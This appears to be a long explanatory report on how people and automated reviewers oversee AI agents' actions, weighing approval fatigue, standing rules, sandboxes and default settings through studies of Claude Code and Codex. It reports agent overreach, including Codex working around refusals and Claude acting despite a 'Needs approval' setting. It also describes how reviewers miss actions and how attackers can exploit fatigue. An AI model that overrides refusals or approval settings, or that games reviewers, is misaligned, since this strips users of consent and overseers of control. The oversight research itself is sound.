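A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. After a while it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a request to buy superseal.cc could let the owner answer "not this name" or "don't buy any domain". If the owner could only refuse, the agent might reasonably try superseal.net next.

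*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

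The victims couldn't fully recover in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. The reports can't show how often approval requests work, because people rarely post about a deletion they refused.

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that avoids some of the guesswork by holding the agent's changes in a separate area, where the user reviews the actual result before making it permanent. The shop's owner could review a redesigned website the same way. A payment can't stay in a separate area once the seller has the money, so the approval request has to describe the effect correctly in advance.

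### When more requests make people less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The reviewer with five requests reads each carefully, but one who has just approved 300 harmless actions may also approve the dangerous one that follows. The second system may therefore be less safe, even though a person checks more actions.

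Turan's model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

The system gives each action a risk score and asks a reviewer to approve those above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer tires of the requests and approves dangerous actions too. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

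| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if it asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about some actions works better than asking about all. An attacker can also exploit fatigue by placing harmless actions before a malicious one. With C at 25 and a system that asks about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the system asks about only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones before the attack has any chance.

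The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan didn't test on people. The reviewer in the model never rests, but a shop launch might take a week, with time for breaks. Turan labeled two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so the best share for a shop with mostly harmless actions could be far below 64%. Anthropic's results also suggest that reviewers tire, but its testers started with a detection rate of about 17%, far below the perfect detection that Turan assumes.

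The decision rule can include this drop in detection. Suppose 5% of company filings are wrong and each wrong one costs $1,500. At Anthropic's early detection rate of 17%, asking about a filing prevents an average loss of $12.75. If the detection rate has fallen to 5% after fifty other requests, asking prevents only $3.75. The earlier requests therefore add $9 to the expected loss on this filing, or about 18 cents each, plus the $1 each costs to answer. The added loss is larger if several serious decisions come late in the launch.

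It helps to ask about serious decisions early, before the owner tires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests saving requests for decisions that need human judgment and grouping related actions so people can review them together. It also recommends breaks, rotating reviewers, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the action going ahead. A sole owner can take breaks, but has no one to rotate with and has a stake in approving actions that help the shop open.

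### What an approval request should show

The request should start with the owner's words about the action, such as "summary totals only" or "buy superseal.club", so the owner can compare the action with the original instruction without having to remember it. If the owner never mentioned a company, the request should say so.

The details in an approval request should come from the tool call, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. If any details change after the owner approves, the software should ask for approval again, as Link does when a total rises from $60 to $75. The request should also state the consequence of the action, including any power that remains afterwards and how to undo it. The owner should be able to open the supporting evidence, and the request should list anything the software can't determine.

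| Action | Exact details | Consequences to state |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a card | Spending limit, permitted sellers, expiry date, and whether it works more than once | The most the agent could then spend on all its cards, and whether it can raise the limit |
| Buy a domain | The full name, the first charge, the renewal price and the registrant | Whether a refund is possible, whether the domain renews automatically, and any similar trademarks found |
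| File a company | The finished document, with the state, name, owners' shares and responsible party | The yearly cost until someone dissolves it, and what the signer certifies |
| Link an account | The service, the account, each permission and the end date | What the agent could do by combining this with its existing access, and how to revoke it |

For example, a request to form a company might read: "You asked me to launch a small online shop, but you didn't ask for a company. This filing creates a Delaware LLC that you and your web designer own equally. The company will cost about $400 a year until someone dissolves it." An owner who had skimmed "File formation documents?" would be much more likely to notice from this version that the web designer would own half the company.

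Requests to approve a purchase also need some context. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) collected judgments from 15 people on how far an agent should go toward buying something in 270 cases. Besides whether the product suits the user, it lists considerations such as how much evidence there is about the product, whether the purchase is reversible, how the price compares with what the user normally pays, and whether a claim of urgency is credible. If a supplier claims on its page that an offer ends in ten minutes, the request should attribute that claim to the supplier, because the owner might otherwise take it as the agent's own finding and hurry.

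In the study of 960 decisions, the fullest design took 17 seconds longer than the conventional one, or about 28 cents of the owner's time at $60 an hour. That is little to spend on checking a company filing, but a lot to spend on checking a free database that holds no data yet.

How useful a person's answer is depends partly on when the agent asks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the checks during the task, which also cut completion time by 13.5%. Because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it, the agent should confirm the shop's name before it buys the domain, files the company papers and opens accounts under that name.

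### From code to cards and companies

No study cited here measured how often owners refuse a wrong card, domain, company or account link. The testers in Anthropic's study had to judge technical commands, while a shop owner knows the shop's name and who should own the company. Owners could catch errors in those details much more often than the testers caught bad commands. They could do just as poorly as the testers with an unfamiliar permission or a tax choice, which they may not understand even after reading it carefully.

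A shop launch also involves far fewer major decisions than a day of coding. Fatigue may matter less if the owner sees only five or six requests, but more if those requests are mixed in with dozens of minor ones. People miss bad actions outside coding too. Salerno and colleagues report that in Yan's study, 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks, and they explicitly approved most of its overreaching actions.

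Programmers often find out about a mistake soon after approving it, when the program stops working. A domain owner who approves the wrong renewal setting may not find out until the domain lapses a year later, and so gets little chance to learn which details to check.

A business can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors among real requests, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. For example, it could send a request for a misspelled domain that the software would not buy even if the reviewer approved it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees. A few tests also give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches nine of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

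## Can standing rules or an automated reviewer replace the person?

People who miss bad actions when asked to approve them might do better by setting rules in advance or leaving the checking to an automated reviewer. In August 2026, Yan compared both options with approval of every action. The 113 participants lived in the US and worked outside the software industry, so they resemble a shop owner more closely than Anthropic's testers do.

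### A simulated day with 18 actions

The user's goals required 11 of the scripted assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, but no label saying whether the task required it. They worked under one of three systems:

- Approval of every action. The 34 people in this group allowed or refused all 18.
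- Automated review. A language model had judged each action before the study began. It either let the action through or passed it to the participant, and it couldn't block anything itself. This group had 44 people.
- Standing rules. Before the day began, 35 people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

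| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

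The rules did so badly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 by hand and 15 ran automatically. Salerno and colleagues summarize the study by saying that people explicitly approved most of the overreach, but this is true only of this group.

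The two unwanted purchases followed the same pattern.

| Purchase nobody had asked for | Approved under approval of every action | Approved under automated review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

It isn't clear why people with "ask" rules were more lenient. Participants who chose "never" got no requests in that category, so the strictest people may be missing from the last column. That can't explain much of the leniency on purchases, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending. Even if the other four had all refused the insurance, the approval rate would have been 54%. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

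A spending limit wouldn't have helped here. The ride the user wanted cost more than either unwanted purchase, so "ask me about anything over $30" would have held up the ride and let the insurance and the lounge through. A rule tied to the task, such as "pay for the airport ride and nothing else", would have allowed the ride and stopped the other two. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on what a person keeps approving, such as one that allows messages to a familiar recipient but still requires approval for new ones. The person would have to confirm each new rule.

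Firmer rules would have worked well for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". If those 23 had chosen "never" and made the same decisions otherwise, the group would have blocked about 53% of all overreach instead of 40%. But they couldn't have known this in advance, and a person who rules out all access to bank records may later want help with a budget.

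Yan assigned the first participants to the three systems at random, then put all later recruits in the standing-rules group, which had ended up smaller than the others. This could have distorted the comparison. Among the early participants alone, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 of them had set rules.

Other limits of the study matter more for a shop. The session lasted about 11 minutes and nobody risked their own money. The four broad categories may also have pushed people toward choosing "ask", which rules about named suppliers or amounts might not do. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than a decent agent would produce. That may be one reason people refused about 60% of the overreach when they saw every action, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

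The 53.9% for automated review is a poor measure of the reviewing model, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task required, including the airport ride.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

The automated reviewer in Claude Code does block actions itself. Anthropic describes the order in which the software handles each one:

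1. Most of the user's own rules come first. A matching rule allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. Very broad permissions, such as one that allows any shell command, stop working while the reviewer is on.
2. Reading files, searching and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review.
3. For nearly everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
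4. If the quick filter objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it there.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Step 1 lets an owner keep some decisions. An "ask" rule on a company-formation tool prompts the owner for approval even when the reviewer would have allowed the filing. But an "allow" rule also takes effect before the reviewer, so an owner who once clicked "always allow" for a domain-buying tool has usually exempted those purchases from its review.

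The automated reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. Leaving out the results keeps instructions planted on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate check scans incoming pages and warns the agent about suspicious text.

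Anthropic tested other inputs for the reviewer. It was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The reviewer checks whether the user authorized each action, and it's supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. General requests don't count as consent for the most dangerous steps. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, but "force-push this branch" does. Some blocks apply no matter what the user says, including the built-in block on sending private data out.

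Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The automated reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so a limit is lost if the software has condensed the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a refusal rule for any limit that must always hold.

### What the first tests measured

In March 2026 Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of actions.

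| Actions tested | Error | Quick filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the quick filter had rightly stopped. This is probably a good trade for an agent that works all day, because a reviewer with an 8.5% false-alarm rate would interfere with about one ordinary action in 12.

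The 17% is the most relevant figure for overreach, but also the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. The same error could let an agent buy three more domains after a shop owner had approved only one.

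Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every request carefully. Since March, it has changed the reviewer's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

The 17% is based on 52 actions by agents that were trying to help, so it also doesn't conflict with the 11% of planted commands the reviewer missed in the 1,053-tester study. Neither test included a card, a domain or a company filing. Outside testers have also attacked the reviewer and found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed.

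### Harm in flagged sessions

Those tests counted blocked actions. Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions with and without the reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a grade of 7 or more out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a live database.

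Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every level of severity.

This is the only evidence of the three that concerns actual damage, but flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and what looks suspicious enough to flag may depend on the mode. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 reviewed sessions each include six with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six in each group. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 reviewed ones in total, perhaps because they also flag attempts that the reviewer stopped, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for reviewed, even though harm is equally common in both modes.

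These counts are invented, and Anthropic published percentages without the number of sessions they are based on. The bias could also run the other way, because users choose their mode, and someone who turns on the reviewer may be doing longer or riskier work than someone who approves each step. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

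*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox where it can edit files and run commands freely. A separate agent reviews only the actions that would go outside the sandbox.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of those 720. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

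The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial overreach cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead it, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but OpenAI sends the retry through the reviewer, which can refuse again.

The sandbox would save less work in a shop launch. The agent could write product pages inside it, but buying a domain, issuing a card, registering a company and linking an account only take effect outside it.

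### Fixed rules, model review and user approval

Research systems and commercial products differ in how they let users control agents. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals and examined five products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, its agent mode, and Codex. Some systems use more than one method of control.

| How the system enforces the user's limits | Research systems, of 21 | Products, of 5 |
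|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software applies fixed checks | 12 | 1 |
| A model judges whether an action complies | 3 | 2 |
| The user decides each time | 3 | 4 |

Fixed checks are the most predictable. A rule that allows payments only to three named suppliers gives the same result every time, and text on a web page can't change it. But the rule is hard to write. Twelve of the 21 proposals are meant to spare users this work, for example by letting them write in plain language or by having a model predict the rules from the request. Any mistake a model makes then becomes part of the rule. Wang and colleagues cite one system whose automatically written rules included only 71% of the necessary restrictions.

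Eleven of the 21 proposals express their rules in a mathematically precise form. None fully combines precise rules and predictable enforcement with little work for the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Being unable to do so would be a serious problem for a shop, because its suppliers, staff and budgets change.

The products are much better at letting users change their minds, but they mostly offer a choice between constant approval requests and an automated reviewer whose workings users can't see. In ordinary ChatGPT chats, users couldn't approve a type of action in advance. Codex let users turn its reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once, so an owner couldn't have it check file changes while personally approving payments.

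Sometimes the user may not know which approval method is in force. This appears to have happened when Claude created the draft email despite a "Needs approval" setting. The tool call was tagged as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. Michael and Roesner conclude that a model had made the approval decision in the user's place without telling them. They found no way to turn this off except by removing access to the tool.

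The survey compares designs but doesn't measure which stops the most bad actions. It dates from spring and early summer 2026, and these products change quickly.

### What a reviewer knows about a company filing

An automated reviewer can usually tell from a coding agent's command what will happen, and where it can't, the software can check. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, for example, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. Many mistakes are also reversible. In the tests for *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares automated approvers for coding agents, the software rolls back any command that an approver blocks, but a state filing office offers no such rollback.

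A company filing or an order from a new supplier depends more on facts outside the computer.

| Question | Can a reviewer tell from the owner's messages and the tool call? |
|---|---|
| Did the owner ask for a company? | Yes |
| Does the filing list the owners that the owner named? | Yes, if the owner named them |
| Does the web designer really own half the business? | No, unless the owner has said so |
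| Is this the supplier the owner approved? | Yes, if the owner named one |
| Is the cheaper supplier's quote genuine? | No |
| Has the owner promised this order to the usual supplier? | No, unless the owner has said so |

An automated reviewer could therefore catch two mistakes that a tired person might miss. It could be quite good at catching a company that nobody requested. The instruction "Launch a small online shop" doesn't mention a company, so a reviewer that treats the agent's own ideas as unauthorized should stop the filing. It could also notice that an owner who wrote "I'm the only owner" is about to get a company with two members.

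The supplier change is harder for an automated reviewer to judge. If the owner wrote "order from our usual supplier" without giving a name, the reviewer has nothing to compare with the name on the order. A reviewer like Claude Code's also wouldn't see the page where the agent found the quote. This protects the reviewer from instructions on that page but hides any signs there that the seller is fraudulent.

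Wang and colleagues argue that decisions like these need a person, because some of the relevant facts are in nobody's instructions and no model, however capable, can supply them. This is true of facts such as who owns half the company, but the argument also depends on people applying what they know when asked. Before the simulated day, some of Yan's participants named things an assistant should never do. The assistant later made 56 requests to do things that the participant being asked had ruled out, and participants approved 24 of them.

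Owners can write down some of the facts an automated reviewer would otherwise lack. Claude Code's reviewer reads a plain-language description of which servers, code repositories and services an organization trusts. A shop's version might list the owners, the exact company name, the approved suppliers and any orders already promised. The agent shouldn't be able to edit this list. Similarly, Claude Code ignores reviewer settings kept in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions.

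When Claude works in a web browser, Anthropic sets fixed rules for types of action instead of leaving most of these decisions to its automated reviewer. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and account creation in every mode, even when a particular purchase looks safe, and requires the user's explicit permission before Claude grants an authorization, such as access to another account. For work that involves money or messages in the user's name, the guide advises people to stay close or go back to manual approval.

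An automated reviewer is still useful for small actions that aren't worth a person's time. Suppose 5% of domain purchases were wrong and the reviewer caught 83% of those, as it did with overreach in code. On $12 domains, it would prevent an average loss of 50 cents per purchase. That is less than the dollar's worth of attention the owner would spend on a review, but far more than a model's decision should cost.

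For larger actions, the value of adding a person depends on whether they catch what the reviewer misses. With the same rates, a $1,500 company filing still loses an average of $12.75 after automated review. If the owner stops half of the wrong filings that get through, asking saves another $6.38. If the owner stops only 5% of them, as the testers did with the commands that Claude Code's reviewer allowed, asking saves 64 cents, which is less than the dollar it costs. The testers had no information that the reviewer lacked, but an owner who reads that the web designer will hold half the company does have such information, provided the request states it plainly.

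## How much friction should the default settings impose?

Owners can combine approvals, limits and automated review in many ways, but those who never open the settings get the default combination. A lenient default gives them too little protection, while a strict one may annoy people with so many approval requests that they turn off more checks than they should.

### How people move away from a default

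Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code when it still asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic didn't describe its automated reviewer until a month later, so in most of these sessions probably nothing replaced the person's approval.

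Anthropic thinks the rise reflects growing trust, but adds that some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences. The figures also compare different people. The study covered users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that much may have wanted fewer questions from the start.

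Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving every step. But the higher rate doesn't show that these users stopped more harmful actions, since people most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

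Watching an agent and interrupting it also works better for code than for purchases. Anthropic points out that programmers can test code before releasing it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to the company's Work agent, warns that the stop button may not help and that users should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system. An owner who notices 30 seconds after the agent bought the wrong domain is too late to stop the purchase.

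### From manual approval to automated review

At the end of 2025, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to edit them or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would adopt the same default within a week on Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, automated review was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or VS Code.

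Part of Anthropic's argument was that people were already bypassing the old default. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can do almost anything. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of Codex users in its internal traffic also allowed every command beginning with "python".

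The new default changes who checks the agent's actions, and Anthropic says it also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the February study, 35% of Claude's own stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. In a shop launch, Claude might not ask whether to form a company at all. It still asks questions when the request clearly depends on them, so an owner who wants to choose should say so at the start.

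OpenAI has kept human approval as the starting point. In September it recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks in the ChatGPT desktop app, and users could select automated review or full access only after turning them on in the settings. For companies, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives "Always ask" as the default for actions that change something in a connected app.

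| Product | Starting setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a person at the screen | An automated reviewer checks actions |
| Claude Code, started by a script | Manual approval |
| Claude Code, in organizations with its settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual approval |
| Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app | Free work inside the project folder; approval to use the internet or go outside the folder |
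| ChatGPT workspace agents | Approval for every action that changes something in a connected app |

Cautious users therefore have to change a setting in Claude Code, while impatient users have to change one at OpenAI. Both companies describe the same fatigue and have built similar reviewers, so their evidence doesn't establish a single correct default.

### Approve every consequential action

An approval request is the last chance to use what only the owner knows, such as who owns half the business, before a state files the papers or a seller takes the money. Regular requests may also help the owner stay able to answer them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for developers to add friction at well-chosen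 points. For example, an owner who approved each of the shop's connections to other services will have some idea what to disconnect after a leak.

The main objection is that people tire of the questions and turn them off, which leaves them less protected than a milder default would. That has happened in programming, where an agent may ask hundreds of times a day. But most actions aren't consequential. In the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would hardly tire anyone. A shop launch probably has a larger share of serious steps than the coding work that dominates those figures, but it has far fewer steps.

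### Approve limits, then leave the agent alone

Under this default, the owner sets the card's limit, chooses the suppliers and decides what access the agent has to each service, and the agent works freely within those limits. The owner makes these decisions once, while still paying attention, and knows roughly how much could go wrong. If the card has a $400 limit, the owner can't lose much more than $400 through it, whether the agent misreads the request, follows a planted instruction or gets stuck in a loop.

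A limit allows any purchase within it, good or bad, and people often set limits too loosely, for example by allowing any Python program. In March, Anthropic described sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

The platform could set most of these limits in advance. It could give a new shop's agent a card that works only at three named suppliers and a mailbox connection that can only read orders, so the owner would need to change only what doesn't fit. An owner who widened a limit would at least see what more the agent could do.

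### Rely on automated review

Supporters of automated review compare it with how people handle approvals in practice. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than its automated reviewer did, and many users work with approvals off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. That gives people much less reason to switch the checks off.

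Besides lacking facts that only the owner knows, an automated reviewer can make mistakes that spread further than a person's. An attacker who finds a way past a widely used reviewer can try it on every shop that uses it, whereas a tired owner who approves a bad payment affects only their own shop. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's reviewer isn't meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

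In Claude Code, a user's "ask" rules still apply alongside automated review, but someone who never opens the settings won't have written any. A platform that makes automated review the default for a shop should therefore include a few such rules from the start.

### Let autonomy grow with a good record

Employers usually give a new bookkeeper a small budget and raise it after a few good months. An agent could earn more freedom the same way, and the February study suggests that many users already treat agents this way. The owner would answer more questions at first, when nobody knows how reliable the agent is, and fewer later.

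*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding system that learns from the user's past decisions how often to check in. In one test, a simulated user who approved 95% of requests got fewer check-ins, and the system stopped requiring approval of low-risk plans. It still required approval when there were high-risk signs, such as changes to security-sensitive files.

A record of approvals doesn't show that the agent's actions were correct. Claude Code's users approve nearly every request, so a careless user could look like one who has good reason to trust the agent. Michael and Roesner make a related objection to systems that turn a single decision into a lasting rule, because the same answer may not suit later circumstances.

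A fairer record would count only actions that someone later checked, for example by matching charges to deliveries. It would also track each type of action separately and start again when the model changes. Such a record grows slowly. Ten correct charges in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and 40 with a rate of about 7%. The owner would need about 300 to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. A shop that forms only one company never builds a record for company filings.

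### One launch, 49 actions

Suppose the agent forms one company, buys one domain, issues one card, links six services and makes 40 charges. In the study of 960 decisions, the median time per request was 33.2 seconds for the design that stated each action's consequence. At that rate, the owner would take about 27 minutes to answer all 49 requests, about 5 minutes if the agent asked about everything except the charges, and about 1 minute if it asked only about the company and the card.

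"Yes" in the table means that the owner gets a question about the mistake, not that the owner will catch it.

| Mistake | All 49 (27 minutes) | First nine (5 minutes) | Company and card (1 minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filing makes the web designer a half owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The card's limit is $4,000 instead of $400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent picks superseal.cc instead of superseal.club | Yes | Yes | No |
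| The newsletter service gets access to the whole mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent orders $30 of boxes from the wrong supplier | Yes | No | No |
| The agent pays for two services that do the same job | Yes, but each charge looks normal | No | No |
| The agent overwrites the domain's mail settings after launch | No | No | No |

No policy catches the last mistake because it isn't one of the 49 actions. It costs nothing and creates no account, so someone listing the launch's big decisions could easily forget it.

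Asking about the 40 charges accounts for 22 of the 27 minutes. At $60 an hour, that is $22 of the owner's time. If the charges average $10 and 5% are wrong, the agent wastes $20. Asking about every charge would therefore cost more than it could save, even if the owner caught every mistake. The exceptions are charges that can end up costing more than their initial price, such as a new subscription or an order from an unfamiliar seller. If six of the 40 charges are like this, asking about only those adds a little over three minutes. The owner can check the rest afterward on a single list, while there is still time to dispute them.

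Asking about the domain and the six links adds about 4 minutes to the shortest policy, or $4 of the owner's time. By the decision rule, those seven questions are worthwhile if the possible losses total more than about $155, assuming 5% of actions are wrong and the owner catches half of them. A single link to a full mailbox could cost more than that.

Asking about everything also means that some serious requests come later, when the owner may be tired. If the agent links the sixth service after 30 small purchases, the request for mailbox access is the 39th the owner sees, compared with the ninth under the nine-question policy.

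Automated review could cover all 49 actions without taking any of the owner's time. Its success at catching the mistakes in the table would depend largely on what the owner had written down, such as the exact web address and the usual supplier's name. A growing record of correct actions would change little during the launch. Answering the first nine requests and the next ten charges would take the owner about 10 minutes, and ten correct charges would still provide very little evidence about the other 30.

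The nine-question policy therefore looks like the best of the three for this launch, provided the card has a firm limit and the agent also asks about unusual charges. An owner who gives the agent ten launches a month would have to answer 90 questions and could reasonably replace some of them with standing rules.

### When nobody answers

Any default that relies on a person's approval also needs a rule for when that person doesn't respond. Usually the agent should treat silence as a refusal, because the owner may be asleep and hasn't agreed to anything. When a script starts Claude Code and nobody is there to respond, it denies any call that needs approval, unless the user has set up a rule or another way to approve it. It also denies an action if the server that reviews it gives no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

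A refusal doesn't have to stop the whole job. While the company filing is on hold, the agent can write product pages or compare hosting prices. It can also save its questions and send them together. If an owner takes 20 minutes to notice each request, asking nine questions one at a time delays the launch by three hours. Sending all nine at once cuts the delay to 20 minutes, though some questions depend on the answers to others.

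Treating silence as "no" is sometimes unsafe. Suppose the agent asks whether to renew the shop's main domain for $10 while the owner is on vacation. If the agent doesn't renew it, the shop saves $10 but could lose its web address. The owner should decide in advance what the agent does if no answer comes, and the request should state that default and the deadline. The better default is usually the one that is easier to recover from, which means paying for a renewal but waiting to form a new company.

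If the owner approves a request late, the software should check the details again before it acts. When the owner approves a $300 order on Thursday that the agent proposed on Monday, the price or the need may have changed. The software should treat an out-of-office reply as no answer.

### Who should set the default

The platform usually decides first how much friction to impose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy instead of letting it follow from the agent's abilities. Unlike any single owner, a developer can see how thousands of people use a setting. But it also has an interest in asking for approval less often, because an agent that runs for longer gets more use. Anthropic promoted its new default partly by reporting that customers who adopted automated review complete about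 25% more code changes.

Users know their own shops best, but many will never compare the options. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers and the organizations that deploy agents should share it. The platform should choose safe defaults for the shop's owner and make any loosening of them easy to see. In manual mode, Claude Code's approval request for a shell command now offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a single click both approves that command and changes the mode for the rest of the session.

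An employer has the strongest claim to choose the default settings when the company bears the loss. Garner Health made automated review the default for all 550 employees. OpenAI does the same for its own use of Codex, and also requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox and ask for approval before it contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Employees can work without constant approval requests, but they can't switch to full access.

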